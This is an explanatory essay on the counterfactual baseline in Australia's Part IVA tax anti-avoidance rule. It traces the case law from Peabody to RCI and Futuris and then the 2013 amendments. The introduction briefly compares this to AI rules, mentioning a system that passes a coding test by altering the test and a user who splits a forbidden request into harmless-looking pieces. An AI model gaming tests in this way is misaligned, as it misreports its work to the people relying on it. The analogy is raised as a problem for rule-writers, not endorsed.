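# The counterfactual baseline in Australia's Part IVA anti-avoidance rule, and what it offers a rule for AI behaviour

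## How Part IVA works and why it needs a baseline

Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936 is Australia's general anti-avoidance rule for income tax. Such a rule defeats arrangements that people make to avoid tax while complying with the detailed tax rules. Part IVA covers schemes entered into or carried out after 27 May 1981. It lets the Commissioner of Taxation, who administers the tax, cancel a "tax benefit" that a taxpayer obtained through a scheme if someone took part in the scheme for the dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit.

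A benefit is the difference between what happened, which the taxpayer's records will usually show, and what would have happened without the scheme, which nobody can observe. Australian lawyers call a proposed account of what would have happened an "alternative postulate" or a "counterfactual". "Baseline" is a plainer word that also works outside tax. Courts and Parliament have argued for three decades over how to choose the baseline.

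People who write rules for AI systems face a similar problem. A system can pass a coding test by altering the test instead of writing code that works, and a user can break a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless. A catch-all rule against such conduct has to identify what the conduct gained by comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise, such as a failed test or an honest pass. Australian tax law has a long line of cases on that comparison.

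### Why detailed rules invite a general one

Income tax law applies to defined events, such as a sale, a dividend or a payment of interest. These detailed definitions let people work out in advance what they will owe, but they also let a well-advised taxpayer look for a way to get the same money without triggering the defined event. This is avoidance rather than fraud, because the taxpayer hides nothing and each step has the legal effect it appears to have. Parliament can close a gap once it knows about it, but by then people have used it, and the new rule has gaps too. A general anti-avoidance rule covers methods that nobody foresaw. It also makes tax somewhat less certain, since a taxpayer who has obeyed every specific rule may still owe more.

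A textbook chapter from Sydney University Press groups Part IVA with other provisions that let the Commissioner tax on the basis of facts that did not occur. These provisions all rest on the assumption that taxing the facts that did occur would defeat the policy of the Act. Part IVA applies the most broadly of them.

A hypothetical case shows why the actual facts are not enough. An owner has an asset that has risen in value. Selling it directly would add 100 to her taxable income. Instead, she follows her adviser's plan and moves it through several related companies in stages, and each stage qualifies for some relief under the Act. The buyer ends up with the asset and the owner with the money, but her taxable income has not increased. On the facts that occurred, she owes no tax on the sale. To tax her, someone has to decide what other facts the tax should be based on.

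### What section 260 could not do

Before Part IVA, the general anti-avoidance rule was section 260 of the same Act. It made an arrangement "absolutely void" as against the Commissioner so far as it had the purpose or effect of avoiding tax or altering who bore it. Read literally, the section would have covered a farmer who gave a field to his son. Judges therefore narrowed it. Among other limits, they held that taxpayers could choose freely between options the Act itself offered. By the late 1970s the section had little force left.

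Section 260's other defect was that it could strike an arrangement down but gave no power to put a taxable transaction in its place. Striking the arrangement down was enough when, for example, a doctor routed her fees through a family company. The Commissioner could ignore the company and tax the doctor on the fees, which were clearly income. But ignoring the stages of the staged sale left no sale at all, only an owner who for tax purposes still held her asset and had no gain to tax. The Commissioner could not argue that she would otherwise have sold it without the stages and so owed tax on 100, because section 260 did not allow tax on a sale that never took place.

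Part IVA replaced section 260 in 1981 and gave the Commissioner a power that section 260 lacked, to add an amount to a taxpayer's income even though the actual transactions produced no such income. Under section 260, the Commissioner could only strike out an arrangement and tax whatever remained. Adding income requires a baseline, because the amount to add can't be found in the actual transactions.

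### The four working parts

In *Hilton International Australia Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation (No 2)* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia dispute over the sale of a Sydney hotel, Justice Younan listed three conditions for the Commissioner's power to cancel a tax benefit: a scheme, a tax benefit in connection with it, and a dominant purpose of obtaining that benefit.

Section 177A of the *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936*, as published on AustLII, a free online database of Australian law, defines a scheme very broadly. The definition covers any agreement, arrangement, understanding, promise or undertaking, whether or not it is legally enforceable, and any plan, proposal, action or course of conduct, including one that a person carries out alone. Almost anything a taxpayer does will fit, and a scheme can include more than the step that produces the tax result, so the parties seldom win or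 lose on this point. In *Hilton*, both sides accepted that the transactions were a scheme. How the Commissioner describes the scheme still matters, because the baseline is what would have happened without *the scheme*. If the Commissioner describes the owner's scheme as the whole sequence of stages, removing it also removes the sale. If the description covers only one transfer in the middle, much of the sequence remains.

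Section 177C defines the tax benefit. The text on AustLII lists nine kinds, including an amount left out of assessable income, a deduction, a capital loss, and freedom from withholding tax (tax that a payer holds back from a payment). For income, the test is whether the amount "would have been included, or might reasonably be expected to have been included" if no one had entered into or carried out the scheme. The first half of that phrase covers cases where the result without the scheme is plain, while the second allows a prediction. Applying either half requires working out what the taxpayer's affairs would have looked like without the scheme, and since 2013 section 177CB has governed how to do that.

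Several details of section 177C affect the size of the tax benefit. The benefit is the amount of income or deduction, not the tax saved on it. It also belongs to a particular year, so a scheme that only defers income from one year to the next produces a benefit in the first. A taxpayer who would have had half of a deduction without the scheme has a benefit only for the other half. Income that a scheme turns into a discount capital gain, which the law taxes lightly, still counts towards the benefit, and a later subsection puts this beyond doubt.

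An exclusion preserves a narrower version of the old freedom to choose. Tax law expressly offers many formal choices, called elections. If income was left out because someone made such an election, there is generally no tax benefit, unless someone carried out the scheme in order to create the circumstances that made the election available. The exclusion has its own baseline, which removes only the election. The missing income is attributable to the election if it would have been included without it.

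The third part is purpose. Under section 177D, Part IVA applies if one would conclude, from a list of eight matters, that a person who entered into or carried out the scheme did so to enable a taxpayer to obtain the benefit. That person need not be the taxpayer, so an adviser's purpose may be enough. Where someone had several purposes, section 177A requires the tax purpose to be the dominant one. The eight matters, in the text on AustLII, are:

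- the manner in which people entered into or carried out the scheme
- its form and substance
- its timing and how long it ran
- the tax result that it would achieve if Part IVA did not exist
- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the financial position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequence for any of them
- the nature of the connection between them

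The test is objective, so a court draws its conclusion from these matters and does not try to discover what anyone was thinking. Suppose the owner's asset passed through four companies in a week, none of the companies did anything else with it, and nobody's finances changed except through the tax. Those facts would point strongly to a tax purpose. If the transfers also freed the asset from old debts that had put buyers off, the court would have to judge whether the tax purpose or the commercial purpose was dominant.

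The last step is cancelling the tax benefit. Under section 177F, the Commissioner may determine that all or part of the missing amount is included in the taxpayer's income, or that all or part of a deduction is not allowable. Because the actual transactions do not bring the added income within any taxing provision, section 177F treats it as income under whichever provision of the Act the Commissioner nominates.

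The same section, in the text on AustLII, also lets the Commissioner make adjustments in a taxpayer's favour. If a scheme has left someone with income they would not otherwise have had, the Commissioner may exclude it from their assessable income where he or she thinks that fair and reasonable. A taxpayer can request this in writing and object to a refusal. For example, if a scheme moved income from one year to the next, the Commissioner can put it back into the first year and remove it from the second, so that the taxpayer does not pay tax on it twice. These adjustments also depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the scheme.

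### One sale, three answers

The baseline enters at two points on the way to a tax bill. It first decides whether any benefit exists, and then it fixes the amount that the Commissioner can cancel. For income, the calculation is a subtraction:

tax benefit = income on the baseline − income in fact

The second term is 0 for the owner, because she did sell in stages. The first depends on what she would have done instead.

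| What the owner would otherwise have done | Income on the baseline | Income in fact | Tax benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold the whole asset plainly | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sold 40 per cent of it plainly and kept the rest | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Kept the asset | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an assumed tax rate of 30 per cent, the owner faces a bill of up to 30 on the first line, up to 12 on the second and nothing on the third. Her conduct is identical in all three, down to the companies she used and the documents she signed, and she may have had the same wish to avoid tax.

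The third line is awkward because section 177D makes the tax benefit a separate condition, which applies whatever the court concludes about purpose. An owner could admit that she chose the stages purely for tax and still fall outside Part IVA if she would otherwise have kept the asset. This has some logic, because on that baseline there would have been no sale and no tax without the scheme, so the revenue has lost nothing. But it also gives a defence to anyone who can credibly say they would never have gone ahead if they had to pay the full tax. Taxpayers' success with such arguments led to the 2013 amendments, which make the third line much harder to reach.

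The second line is less alarming but may come up more often in practice. Real alternatives are seldom all or nothing. An owner might have sold a smaller share, sold a year later, or accepted a lower price from a different buyer. Each alternative gives a different figure, so a judge who is sure that the owner obtained *some* benefit must still work out the amount.

### Who decides, and who must prove it

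The Commissioner first makes a determination under section 177F, then issues an amended assessment that includes the added income, and rules on any objection from the taxpayer. The Commissioner must choose at least one baseline to arrive at a figure for the assessment, but that choice does not bind a court. In *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), four judges of the High Court of Australia held that the existence of a tax benefit must be established "as an objective fact". The case concerned the diverted profits tax, a branch of Part IVA for large multinationals that uses the same provisions on tax benefits. The court therefore makes its own finding about the baseline, even if the Commissioner's opinion was honest and sensible. The drafting fits this reading, because section 177F expressly makes the fair-and-reasonable adjustments depend on the Commissioner's opinion, and section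 177C has no such words.

The taxpayer carries the burden of proof. On an appeal to the Federal Court, section 14ZZO of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 requires the taxpayer to prove both that the assessment is "excessive or otherwise incorrect" and "what the assessment should have been", as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Zappia v Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Section 14ZZK sets the same burden for a taxpayer who goes to a tribunal instead. The usual justification, which Justice Younan repeated in *Hilton* from an earlier case, is that the taxpayer knows the relevant facts and the Commissioner generally does not.

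Putting the burden of proof on the taxpayer is sensible in most tax disputes, because someone who claims a deduction can be expected to have the receipt. The burden is harder to meet when the disputed fact is a baseline. Suppose the Commissioner assesses the owner on 100 and she replies that she would have sold only 40 per cent. If the evidence leaves the judge unable to tell whether she would have, she has not discharged her burden and the assessment stands. Attacking the Commissioner's version is not enough either. The High Court judges in *PepsiCo* approved the lower court's statement that proving the Commissioner's postulates unreasonable "does not in itself discharge that burden", although how much more a taxpayer must do remains contentious. The owner needs evidence about a sale she never made: what she wanted the money for, what other buyers had offered, and what she would have done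 on learning that the plain route would add 100 to her taxable income.

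## Predicting what the taxpayer would have done, 1981 to 2013

Until Parliament amended Part IVA in 2013, judges had almost no guidance on applying section 177C's two tests for missing income, "would have been included" and "might reasonably be expected to have been included". Deductions had a matching pair of tests. In *RCI Pty Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2011), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia wrote that the "might" test was for cases in which the evidence supports a reasonable expectation but doesn't prove a fact.

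The large disputes depended on that weaker test. In *RCI*, the Commissioner claimed only that the company might reasonably be expected to have followed the proposed baseline, not that it would have. Even this could be hard to establish. Parliament had foreseen the difficulty for dividend stripping, in which shareholders take a company's accumulated profits in an untaxed form, and wrote a separate provision, section 177E, which deems the reasonable expectation to exist. In other cases, the parties had to argue about what would have happened.

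### The test in Peabody

The High Court gave the leading statement of the test in *Commissioner of Taxation v Peabody* (1994). It held that a reasonable expectation "requires more than a possibility". The expectation involves a prediction of what would have taken place without the scheme, and that prediction must be "sufficiently reliable for it to be regarded as reasonable". The court did not quantify the reliability required.

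The case concerned the Pozzolanic group, which dealt in fly ash, a residue of burnt coal used in concrete. *Peabody v FC of T and Part IVA* (Cassidy, 1995) reports that TEP Holdings held 62 per cent of the shares as trustee of the Peabody Family Trust, and a Mr Kleinschmidt held the other 38 per cent. The Peabody side wanted to buy him out and then sell part of the business to the public. They bought his shares through a separate company rather than the trust, and later moved value from those shares into the ones the trust already held.

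The Commissioner assessed Mrs Peabody, a beneficiary of the trust. On the Commissioner's baseline, TEP Holdings would have bought the Kleinschmidt shares itself and resold them at a taxable profit, part of which would have been Mrs Peabody's income.

This prediction failed because a company could claim a rebate of the tax on dividends from the Kleinschmidt shares, whereas a trustee could not. Buying through the trust would therefore have been a worse way of doing the same deal, and the Commissioner had no convincing reason why the Peabodys would have chosen it. The judges in *RCI* later cited *Peabody* as a case that the taxpayer won by showing that the tax consequences of the Commissioner's baseline made no sense. Cassidy thought that parts of the High Court's judgment might worry taxpayers, but that the judgment also significantly limited Part IVA's scope, which would keep the rule from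 discouraging ordinary business and family transactions.

So tax was part of the prediction from the beginning, but in *Peabody* it affected only the choice between two ways of buying the same shares. Nobody won by arguing that the tax would have stopped the purchase altogether, an argument that came later.

### Cases where the baseline was easy

The prediction was easy when the taxpayer had little choice about the underlying transaction. In *Commissioner of Taxation v Spotless Services Ltd* (1996), a company deposited a large sum of spare cash in the Cook Islands, at a lower interest rate than it could get in Australia, because the interest would be free of Australian tax. The company was always going to deposit the money somewhere, so without the scheme it would have earned taxable interest in Australia.

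In *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart* (2004), the High Court of Australia considered a married couple who borrowed to buy a home and to refinance an investment property. Only the interest on the investment borrowing was deductible. Their lender let them split the loan in two and direct every repayment to the home part. The unpaid interest on the investment part compounded, and the couple claimed it all as a deduction. The obvious baseline was an ordinary loan for the same two properties, with repayments going towards both. The couple needed to borrow in any event, so only the terms of the loan were in question. The tax benefit was the deduction for the extra interest that the unusual terms produced.

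In both cases the baseline included the commercial aim (a deposit, a loan) but not the feature that only tax could explain. Such a baseline is harder to set when the commercial aim is optional, as it often is when a group of companies rearranges its own assets.

### A gateway or a forensic exercise

*Peabody* did not settle what should happen when several predictions are reasonable and lead to different amounts of tax. By 2010 the Commissioner's position was that any one of them was enough. The Commissioner's lawyers described section 177C as "a gateway provision rather than a major forensic exercise". On this view, if a person might reasonably expect the taxpayer to have followed a taxed course, there was a tax benefit, even if an untaxed course was more likely. The court could then move on to purpose, which would be the main test. On the rival reading, the court had to examine all the evidence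 and find what the taxpayer would have done, or might best be expected to have done.

Suppose the evidence suggests that the owner who sold her asset in stages would otherwise most likely have kept it, but that there was a fair chance she would have sold it plainly and added 100 to her income. Her tax benefit is 100 on the gateway reading and nothing on the forensic reading. The words of *Peabody* fit either reading quite well, because "sufficiently reliable" sets a minimum standard, which a court can apply without ranking the predictions that meet it.

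The Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia, usually three judges hearing an appeal, moved towards the forensic reading in *Commissioner of Taxation v Trail Bros Steel & Plastics Pty Ltd* (2010). Trail Bros' employment contracts with Mark and Allan Trail required it to pay into a superannuation (retirement) fund for them. When Parliament capped the deductions for such payments, the company and the two men agreed that it would pay into a new "employee welfare fund" instead. It paid in $210,000 in each of two years and claimed a deduction for the whole amount.

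A tribunal found no tax benefit because it thought that, without the welfare fund, the company would have found some other fully deductible way of making the payments. The trial judge found no evidence of what that other way would have been. He measured the benefit as the difference between $210,000 and the capped deductions. For the first year the caps were $27,170 and $9,782, so the benefit was $173,048. The Commissioner appealed, arguing that the benefit was the full $210,000, and the company appealed, arguing that it was zero. The Full Court dismissed both appeals.

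The case's lasting contribution was a passage on proof. The Commissioner did not have to propose a baseline. Taxpayers could prove their case however they chose, and might not need positive evidence of an alternative if an objective inquiry led inevitably to one. The court would decide on all the evidence what would have happened, or might reasonably be expected to have happened. A taxpayer's testimony about what they would have done counted only so far as it revealed facts relevant to that decision.

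Later in 2010 the Full Court followed the same approach in *Commissioner of Taxation v AXA Asia Pacific Holdings Ltd*, a dispute over the sale of a health insurance business. The Commissioner lost and asked the High Court for leave to appeal, with the gateway argument as the first ground. In March 2011 the High Court refused leave without calling on AXA's barrister. It thought there were "insufficient prospects of disturbing this approach on appeal". The refusal left the Full Court's approach standing, though it was not a ruling on the law.

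The Commissioner tried again in *RCI*, conceding that the proposed baseline might not be the most probable one but contending that "it meets the threshold". The Full Court rejected this. Under the gateway reading, a taxpayer who could not show the Commissioner's baseline to be unreasonable would lose, even if the court was satisfied that the taxpayer would have done something else and owed less. The judges did not think that could be right. They also reasoned that a taxpayer who did show the baseline to be unreasonable would not automatically win. If the owner proves that the buyer the Commissioner had in mind had already withdrawn, but the court finds that she would have sold to someone else at the same price, her benefit is still 100.

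The practical case for the gateway is that it would shorten trials about events that never happened, while the purpose test would still protect people whose reasons were commercial. But it fits badly with the rest of the provision. *Peabody* had held that the benefit must exist as an objective fact, whatever the Commissioner believed, and section 177C requires an amount. If two reasonable baselines give benefits of 40 and 100, the gateway reading offers no obvious way to choose between them except to leave it to the Commissioner.

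The Full Court's own approach created uncertainty, because deciding which prediction is the most reliable requires a judgment on all the evidence, and two judges may easily differ. The court regretted this uncertainty but said that any criticism should be directed at "the architecture of the legislation".

### RCI: a dividend and then a transfer

RCI Pty Ltd, an Australian company in the James Hardie group, owned all the shares in the holding company for the group's American businesses. By about 1995 those businesses had become profitable, while the Australian ones were losing money. On 31 March 1998 the American holding company paid RCI a dividend of US$318 million. It had revalued the shares in its own subsidiary upwards by the same amount and paid the dividend out of the increase, because it did not have that much profit in cash. It paid US$20 million in cash and US$298 million through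 a loan from the group's Australian parent. The dividend was exempt from Australian tax.

The American holding company was worth much less after paying out US$318 million, most of it borrowed. In October 1998 RCI transferred its shares in that company to a Maltese subsidiary for US$94,290,968. The transfer was part of Project Chelsea, a reorganisation meant to put the group's operating businesses under a new foreign parent and list about 15 per cent of that parent on the New York Stock Exchange. The group abandoned the listing in March 1999, when investors would not pay enough. RCI declared a capital gain on the transfer but had enough losses to offset the gain.

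The Commissioner said the purpose of the dividend was to reduce that gain. The Commissioner's baseline kept the transfer but removed most of the dividend. Under that baseline, RCI would have received only the US$20 million in cash, would not have put a further US$50 million into the American company in August 1998, and would have transferred its shares for US$342,061,200. The calculation in Australian dollars was as follows:

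| Step | Amount (A$) |
|---|---|
| Value of the shares on the Commissioner's baseline | 539,613,819 |
| Less cost base (what the shares had cost, for tax purposes) | 15,404,309 |
| Capital gain on the baseline | 524,209,510 |
| Less gain that RCI declared | 45,971,764 |
| Alleged tax benefit | 478,237,746 |
| Tax at 36 per cent on the whole baseline gain | 188,715,424 |

The A$478 million is the difference between a real gain and a hypothetical one, so it depends entirely on the assumption that the transfer would still have happened. The trial judge took it to be the dividend in Australian dollars, and the Full Court corrected her. After losses and credits, the extra tax came to about A$172 million.

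RCI replied that no one in its position would have paid A$188 million in tax to move shares from one of its own companies to another. Without the dividend, it said, the group would never have made the transfer, or would at least have postponed it indefinitely while it looked for something cheaper. If the baseline included no transfer, there was no gain and therefore no tax benefit.

The Commissioner described the scheme both narrowly, as the dividend alone, and widely, as the dividend, the share subscription and the transfer. The choice made only a limited difference. RCI pointed out that the dividend by itself could not produce a capital gain, but both courts held that a benefit need only arise "in connection with" a scheme. On the wide description, removing the scheme also removed the transfer, so the Commissioner had to argue that RCI would have made a similar transfer anyway.

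### Why the trial judge and the Full Court disagreed

In *RCI Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2010), Justice Stone of the Federal Court of Australia ruled for the Commissioner at trial. She saw "a wealth of evidence" that the board had chosen Project Chelsea as the lasting solution to a serious problem. A sub-committee had called the project's commercial rationale compelling. The project required the group to move its operations under a new structure, and the share transfer was part of that move.

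In her view, RCI lacked evidence for its reply. It had called senior executives, a director and the group's outside accountant as witnesses, but its lawyers had asked none of them what the group would have done if the transfer had carried the full tax. She inferred that the answers would not have helped RCI. RCI also submitted that it could have set up and floated a new American company, but she found no proof that it would have. She concluded that RCI had failed to prove the Commissioner's baseline unreasonable.

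The Full Court reversed her in August 2011. It first objected that she had answered the wrong question, since a reasonable baseline from the Commissioner did not establish what RCI would have done. She had some excuse, because an earlier Federal Court judge had described the taxpayer's burden in almost the same terms, saying the taxpayer had to show that the Commissioner's prediction was not reliable enough to be reasonable.

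The judges then made their own prediction. They accepted that the board preferred Project Chelsea to doing nothing and to the other plans it had tested, and that it would have gone ahead even if the expected benefits had been marginally smaller. But this was a voluntary reorganisation. Because a company moving an asset to a subsidiary receives no money from outside, it considers whether the rearrangement is worth its cost, whereas a company selling to an outsider considers price, timing and what the asset contributes.

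That cost would have risen from A$35 million to A$207 million, or from 2.5 per cent of the group's market value to 15 per cent. The judges noted that the larger figure was equivalent to the whole stake the group had planned to list in New York. They held that there was "no possibility, let alone an expectation" that RCI would have gone through with the transfer on those terms.

The judges drew support from documents written at the time. The group's information memorandum had set out the A$35 million cost for shareholders, and the chairman had told them that the costs, "although high", were one-off items which the board had taken great care to contain. A director, Michael Brown, gave unchallenged evidence that his concern in 1997 had been whether the benefits of such a move would outweigh its costs. The court reasoned that if a cost of A$35 million had to be explained to shareholders, one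 of A$207 million would have ended the plan.

The Commissioner argued that the long-term gains from the reorganisation were worth far more than a single payment of A$172 million. The judges answered that the gains were uncertain, as the failed listing later showed, while the tax was certain, and that nobody had put a value on the gains. The second answer is a little hard to reconcile with the burden of proof, because RCI had to show what it would have done, and the group knew better than anyone what it expected to gain. The Commissioner had called no witnesses and did not have to.

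The documents are also weaker evidence than the court took them to be. They all concern a cost of A$35 million, which the group's independent expert had called insignificant for a company of its size. No one at James Hardie had reason to consider how the board would react to A$207 million, because the dividend had already removed most of the gain. The court was therefore extrapolating, which is fairly safe when the cost is six times as high. If the tax had only doubled the cost, the same documents would have supported either answer.

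The judges left several baselines open, saying that the group would have abandoned the reorganisation, deferred it indefinitely, altered it to leave out the transfer, or taken up one of the other plans the board had considered. None of these included the transfer, so none would have produced the gain, and RCI won its appeal without having to prove which one it would have followed.

### Tax cost as a reason for not going ahead

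If tax counts in the prediction, a taxpayer will take the plainly taxed route only when the transaction is worth more than the tax on it:

taxed baseline is likely only if value of the transaction > tax on the plain route

The value of the transaction does not depend on how much tax the scheme saves. So the more tax the transaction would incur without the scheme, the less likely it is that the taxpayer would have gone ahead that way, and the weaker the Commissioner's case becomes. If the saving is large enough, the Commissioner cannot establish a tax benefit.

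The figures in *RCI* illustrate this. A cost of A$35 million was 2.5 per cent of the group's market value, so the group was worth about A$1.4 billion. The last row of the table below is the real case, and the other rows suppose that the dividend had removed a smaller gain.

| Gain the dividend removes (A$m) | Tax on it at 36% (A$m) | Total cost of the plan (A$m) | Share of market value | Likely result on the court's reasoning |
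|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 38.6 | 2.8% | Transfer goes ahead, benefit of 10 |
| 100 | 36 | 71 | 5.1% | Unclear |
| 478 | 172 | 207 | 15% | No transfer, no benefit |

In the first row, the extra cost is marginal, and the court had said that the board would have accepted a marginal change. The Commissioner could therefore tax the A$10 million if the purpose test was also satisfied. In the last row, the dividend and the transfer are the same, but the Commissioner gets nothing. A rule against tax avoidance is flawed if it applies to small savings but not to very large ones.

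A decent argument still supports the court's answer. Section 177C as it then stood required a prediction about what a real company would have done, and real companies count tax among their costs. A judge who ignored tax would not be predicting how the actual board would have behaved. And if RCI would never have made the transfer at full cost, the revenue had lost nothing, as with the owner who would have kept her asset.

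However, RCI did make the transfer. A competitor that moved the same shares without the dividend would have owed the full tax. RCI got the reorganised group and kept the money it would have paid in tax, yet the comparison treated it like a company that had not reorganised. A taxpayer who argues that it would not have gone ahead if it had to pay the tax also comes close to admitting why it included the tax-saving step, but before 2013 this did not help the Commissioner.

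The court's distinction between internal transfers and outside sales somewhat limits the claim that tax would have stopped a transaction. The claim is harder to believe for an outside sale, because the seller can usually pay the tax out of what the buyer pays. But an owner who can comfortably keep the asset may still be able to establish it.

### The separate argument about the dividend's commercial purpose

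RCI also argued that the group had good commercial reasons for paying the dividend whether or not Project Chelsea went ahead. This argument is easy to confuse with the one about tax cost, but it concerned purpose, and the tax cost argument was no defence on that issue. Good commercial reasons could not have answered the Commissioner on tax benefit, because finding the benefit means assuming that no one carried out the scheme, and the dividend was the scheme, however sensible it may have been.

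The commercial reasons for the dividend came from the imbalance between the two countries. By March 1996 the group had about A$194 million of unused Australian tax losses. Accounting rules let it count their future value as an asset only if it was "virtually certain" to use them within three years, and it needed more Australian income to do that. The dividend left the American holding company owing the group's Australian parent US$298 million plus interest. The interest would be deductible in America and taxable in Australia, where the losses would offset it. The group had paid a smaller dividend for similar reasons the year before.

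Justice Stone accepted that the dividend helped with this problem but found that it did so as part of Project Chelsea, since the plans had included some kind of dividend from an early stage. She held that the dominant purpose was to obtain the tax benefit.

The Full Court did not need to decide the point once it had found no benefit, but it said it would have decided it differently. The advantages RCI listed arrived as soon as the dividend was paid, and none depended on the reorganisation. In March 1998 the board had not yet considered whether to put Project Chelsea into effect. The dividend also hindered the project, because the extra American debt ran into American limits on interest deductions and RCI had to put about US$50 million back in. That would be strange if the dividend's only purpose was to prepare for the transfer. The only fact on the other side was the size of the dividend,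 which the judges thought RCI had explained.

The result depended on the ruling about tax cost, not on these views about purpose. Any taxpayer with an optional transaction and a large enough tax bill could try to use that ruling, whereas the views about purpose rest on a close reading of one group's records.

### Futuris: proving a different baseline

Seven months later, another Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia decided *Commissioner of Taxation v Futuris Corporation Limited* (2012). This time Justice Stone and her colleagues found for the taxpayer.

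Futuris wanted to sell its building-products division to the public. Two companies, Bristile and Walshville, owned the division's businesses, and Bristile's were worth about five times as much as Walshville's. Futuris made Bristile a subsidiary of Walshville and floated Walshville in October 1997 for $150 million. On a single day a month earlier, companies in the Futuris group had sold assets to one another at a profit, declared dividends out of the profit, and turned the unpaid dividends into new shares. Those steps raised the cost base of shares within the group. A sale within the group at well below market value then triggered a provision that shifted $82,950,090 of cost base onto the Walshville shares. This reduced Futuris's taxable gain on the float by the same amount.

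The Commissioner offered no alternative transaction, and his baseline was what Futuris had done without the steps that made up the scheme. The trial judge found that, on that baseline, the group would have made two taxable gains on largely the same property, one of $142.3 million when it moved Bristile under Walshville and one of $92.7 million on the float. The gains would have totalled $235 million on a division worth $250 million including its debt. He held that no rational company would have sold on that basis, and that Futuris would very probably have kept the division if there had been no other way to sell it.

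So the tax-cost argument succeeded here too, even though this was a sale to outsiders. The Commissioner called the finding speculation. The Full Court in *Futuris* replied that the trial judge had calculated the gains from undisputed prices and costs, and that the company would have taken such a completely predictable tax bill into account.

Futuris went further than RCI and proved what it would have done instead. Its expert, a Deloitte accountant named Johan Duivenvoorde, compared ways of selling the division by how much they would cost to carry out, their appeal to investors, their tax consequences, and their effects on forecast profits and existing contracts. He concluded that Futuris would most likely have moved Walshville's smaller businesses into Bristile and floated Bristile, the reverse of what it did. Transferring $40 million of businesses would have been cheaper than transferring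 $210 million. The group would have made gains of $95.7 million, compared with $152.3 million under another version of the Walshville float that he considered.

The court found no tax benefit, despite gains of $95.7 million, because section 177C compares the taxpayer's own income, not the group's. On the steps that Duivenvoorde described, the gains would have gone to subsidiaries, and those steps would not have raised Futuris's own gain above what it had declared.

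The evidence was incomplete. The only Futuris officer who testified was the company secretary, and he did not address what the company would have done without the scheme. A draft prospectus for a Bristile float, from about November 1996, did not mention moving Walshville's businesses across. Under cross-examination, Duivenvoorde agreed that he had not considered the return to Futuris, or the tax consequences for its subsidiaries, when he compared his two alternatives. The Commissioner submitted that a reliable prediction needed direct evidence from people who had considered the alternative at the time or knew what the company wanted from a sale.

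The Full Court disagreed. It said such evidence would help, but a prediction could also rest on known values, a stated goal and an expert's experience of how companies sell businesses. The judges wrote that there could be many ways to reach a reliable prediction between starting from a blank slate and merely deleting the scheme. Taxpayers who could afford experts could therefore design an alternative years after the event, if it was commercially sensible and convinced the court.

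Futuris won solely because of the baseline. The trial judge also considered purpose, in case he was wrong about the tax benefit, and found that if there was one, the dominant purpose of the scheme was to obtain it. The Full Court did not review that finding because it made no difference without a tax benefit. Parliament changed the test the following year.

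## What the 2013 amendments changed

On 10 February 2012 the High Court refused the Commissioner leave to appeal in *RCI*, and on 1 March the government announced that it would amend Part IVA. The Explanatory Memorandum to the Parliament of Australia's *Tax Laws Amendment (Countering Tax Avoidance and Multinational Profit Shifting) Bill 2013* gives the government's reasons. Taxpayers had been winning by arguing that, without the scheme, they would have used a different scheme that also avoided tax, put the transaction off indefinitely, or done nothing. The government also doubted that Part IVA worked on schemes that were single steps in a larger commercial deal. *Futuris* raised both problems, but the Federal Court of Australia did not decide that appeal until 19 March, after the announcement.

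Treasury, the department that designs tax law, consulted a roundtable of industry representatives, academics and tax experts, and the government took advice from senior barristers. The roundtable could discuss how to change the law but could not reopen the decision to change it. The government first planned to apply the changes from 2 March 2012. It moved the date to 16 November 2012, the day it published a draft, partly because the public might not have expected the form the amendments took.

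The bill became law on 29 June 2013. The amending Act (Parliament of Australia, 2013) covers every scheme except those that people entered into, or began to carry out, on or before 15 November 2012, so the old case law still governs those earlier schemes.

### Two tests instead of one

The Explanatory Memorandum describes two readings of "would" and "might" in section 177C. Some judges had treated them as separate tests. Under the "would" test, a court removed the scheme and applied the tax law to what was left, while under the "might" test it replaced the scheme with something else. But in *Trail Bros* and *Futuris* the judges seemed to treat the words as a single phrase covering a range of certainty, so that every case required a prediction of what the taxpayer would have done. No court had directly chosen between the two readings.

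The government wanted two tests because each handles cases that the other cannot. Deletion works well when a scheme only creates a deduction, since removing the scheme removes the deduction and leaves everything else intact. It fails when a scheme both earns income and shelters it from tax, because deletion removes the income too. The old section 260 had the same weakness.

Parliament added section 177CB, which controls what a court may assume when it applies section 177C, and left the wording of section 177C unchanged. Subsection 177CB(1) lists the tax results that the new section governs, which in 2013 were income, deductions, capital losses, foreign tax offsets and withholding tax. Parliament has since added several more offsets and credits, which appear in the current text on AustLII.

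Under subsection (2), a finding that a tax result "would have" occurred must rest on a baseline that "comprises only the events or circumstances that actually happened or existed", leaving out those that form part of the scheme. This is called the annihilation approach, and it bars a court from adding events that never happened or removing events that happened outside the scheme.

In the government's example, a man named Sandy enters a scheme that gives him a large immediate deduction and a speculative right to income years later. Without the scheme he has no deduction, so his tax benefit is the whole deduction. He cannot argue that he would have found another deductible investment. In *Trail Bros* the tribunal accepted an argument of this kind from the company, but the Federal Court rejected it for lack of evidence. Under subsection (2) the argument would fail regardless of the evidence.

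Under subsection (3), which deals with "might reasonably be expected", the baseline must be "a reasonable alternative to entering into or carrying out the scheme". This reconstruction approach permits some speculation about how related transactions would have changed. The words "alternative to" are important because, before 2013, a court asked what this taxpayer would have done, and "nothing" was a possible answer. The government explained that the baseline must now be something that could reasonably take the scheme's place.

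### What makes an alternative reasonable

Subsection (4) sets out how to judge whether an alternative is reasonable. Paragraph (a) requires a court to have "particular regard" to the substance of the scheme and to its results for the taxpayer, other than results under Australian income tax law. Paragraph (b) requires it to disregard any income tax results the alternative would have for anyone.

The substance of a deal is its commercial and economic reality, as opposed to its legal form. Suppose a company deposits $1 million for a year and earns a fixed, tax-exempt return of $50,000. In substance, it has made a fixed-term investment whose return is certain. According to the Explanatory Memorandum, a reasonable alternative would be another investment of the same amount and length, with similar risk and return. Buying ordinary shares would not qualify, because the risk is different.

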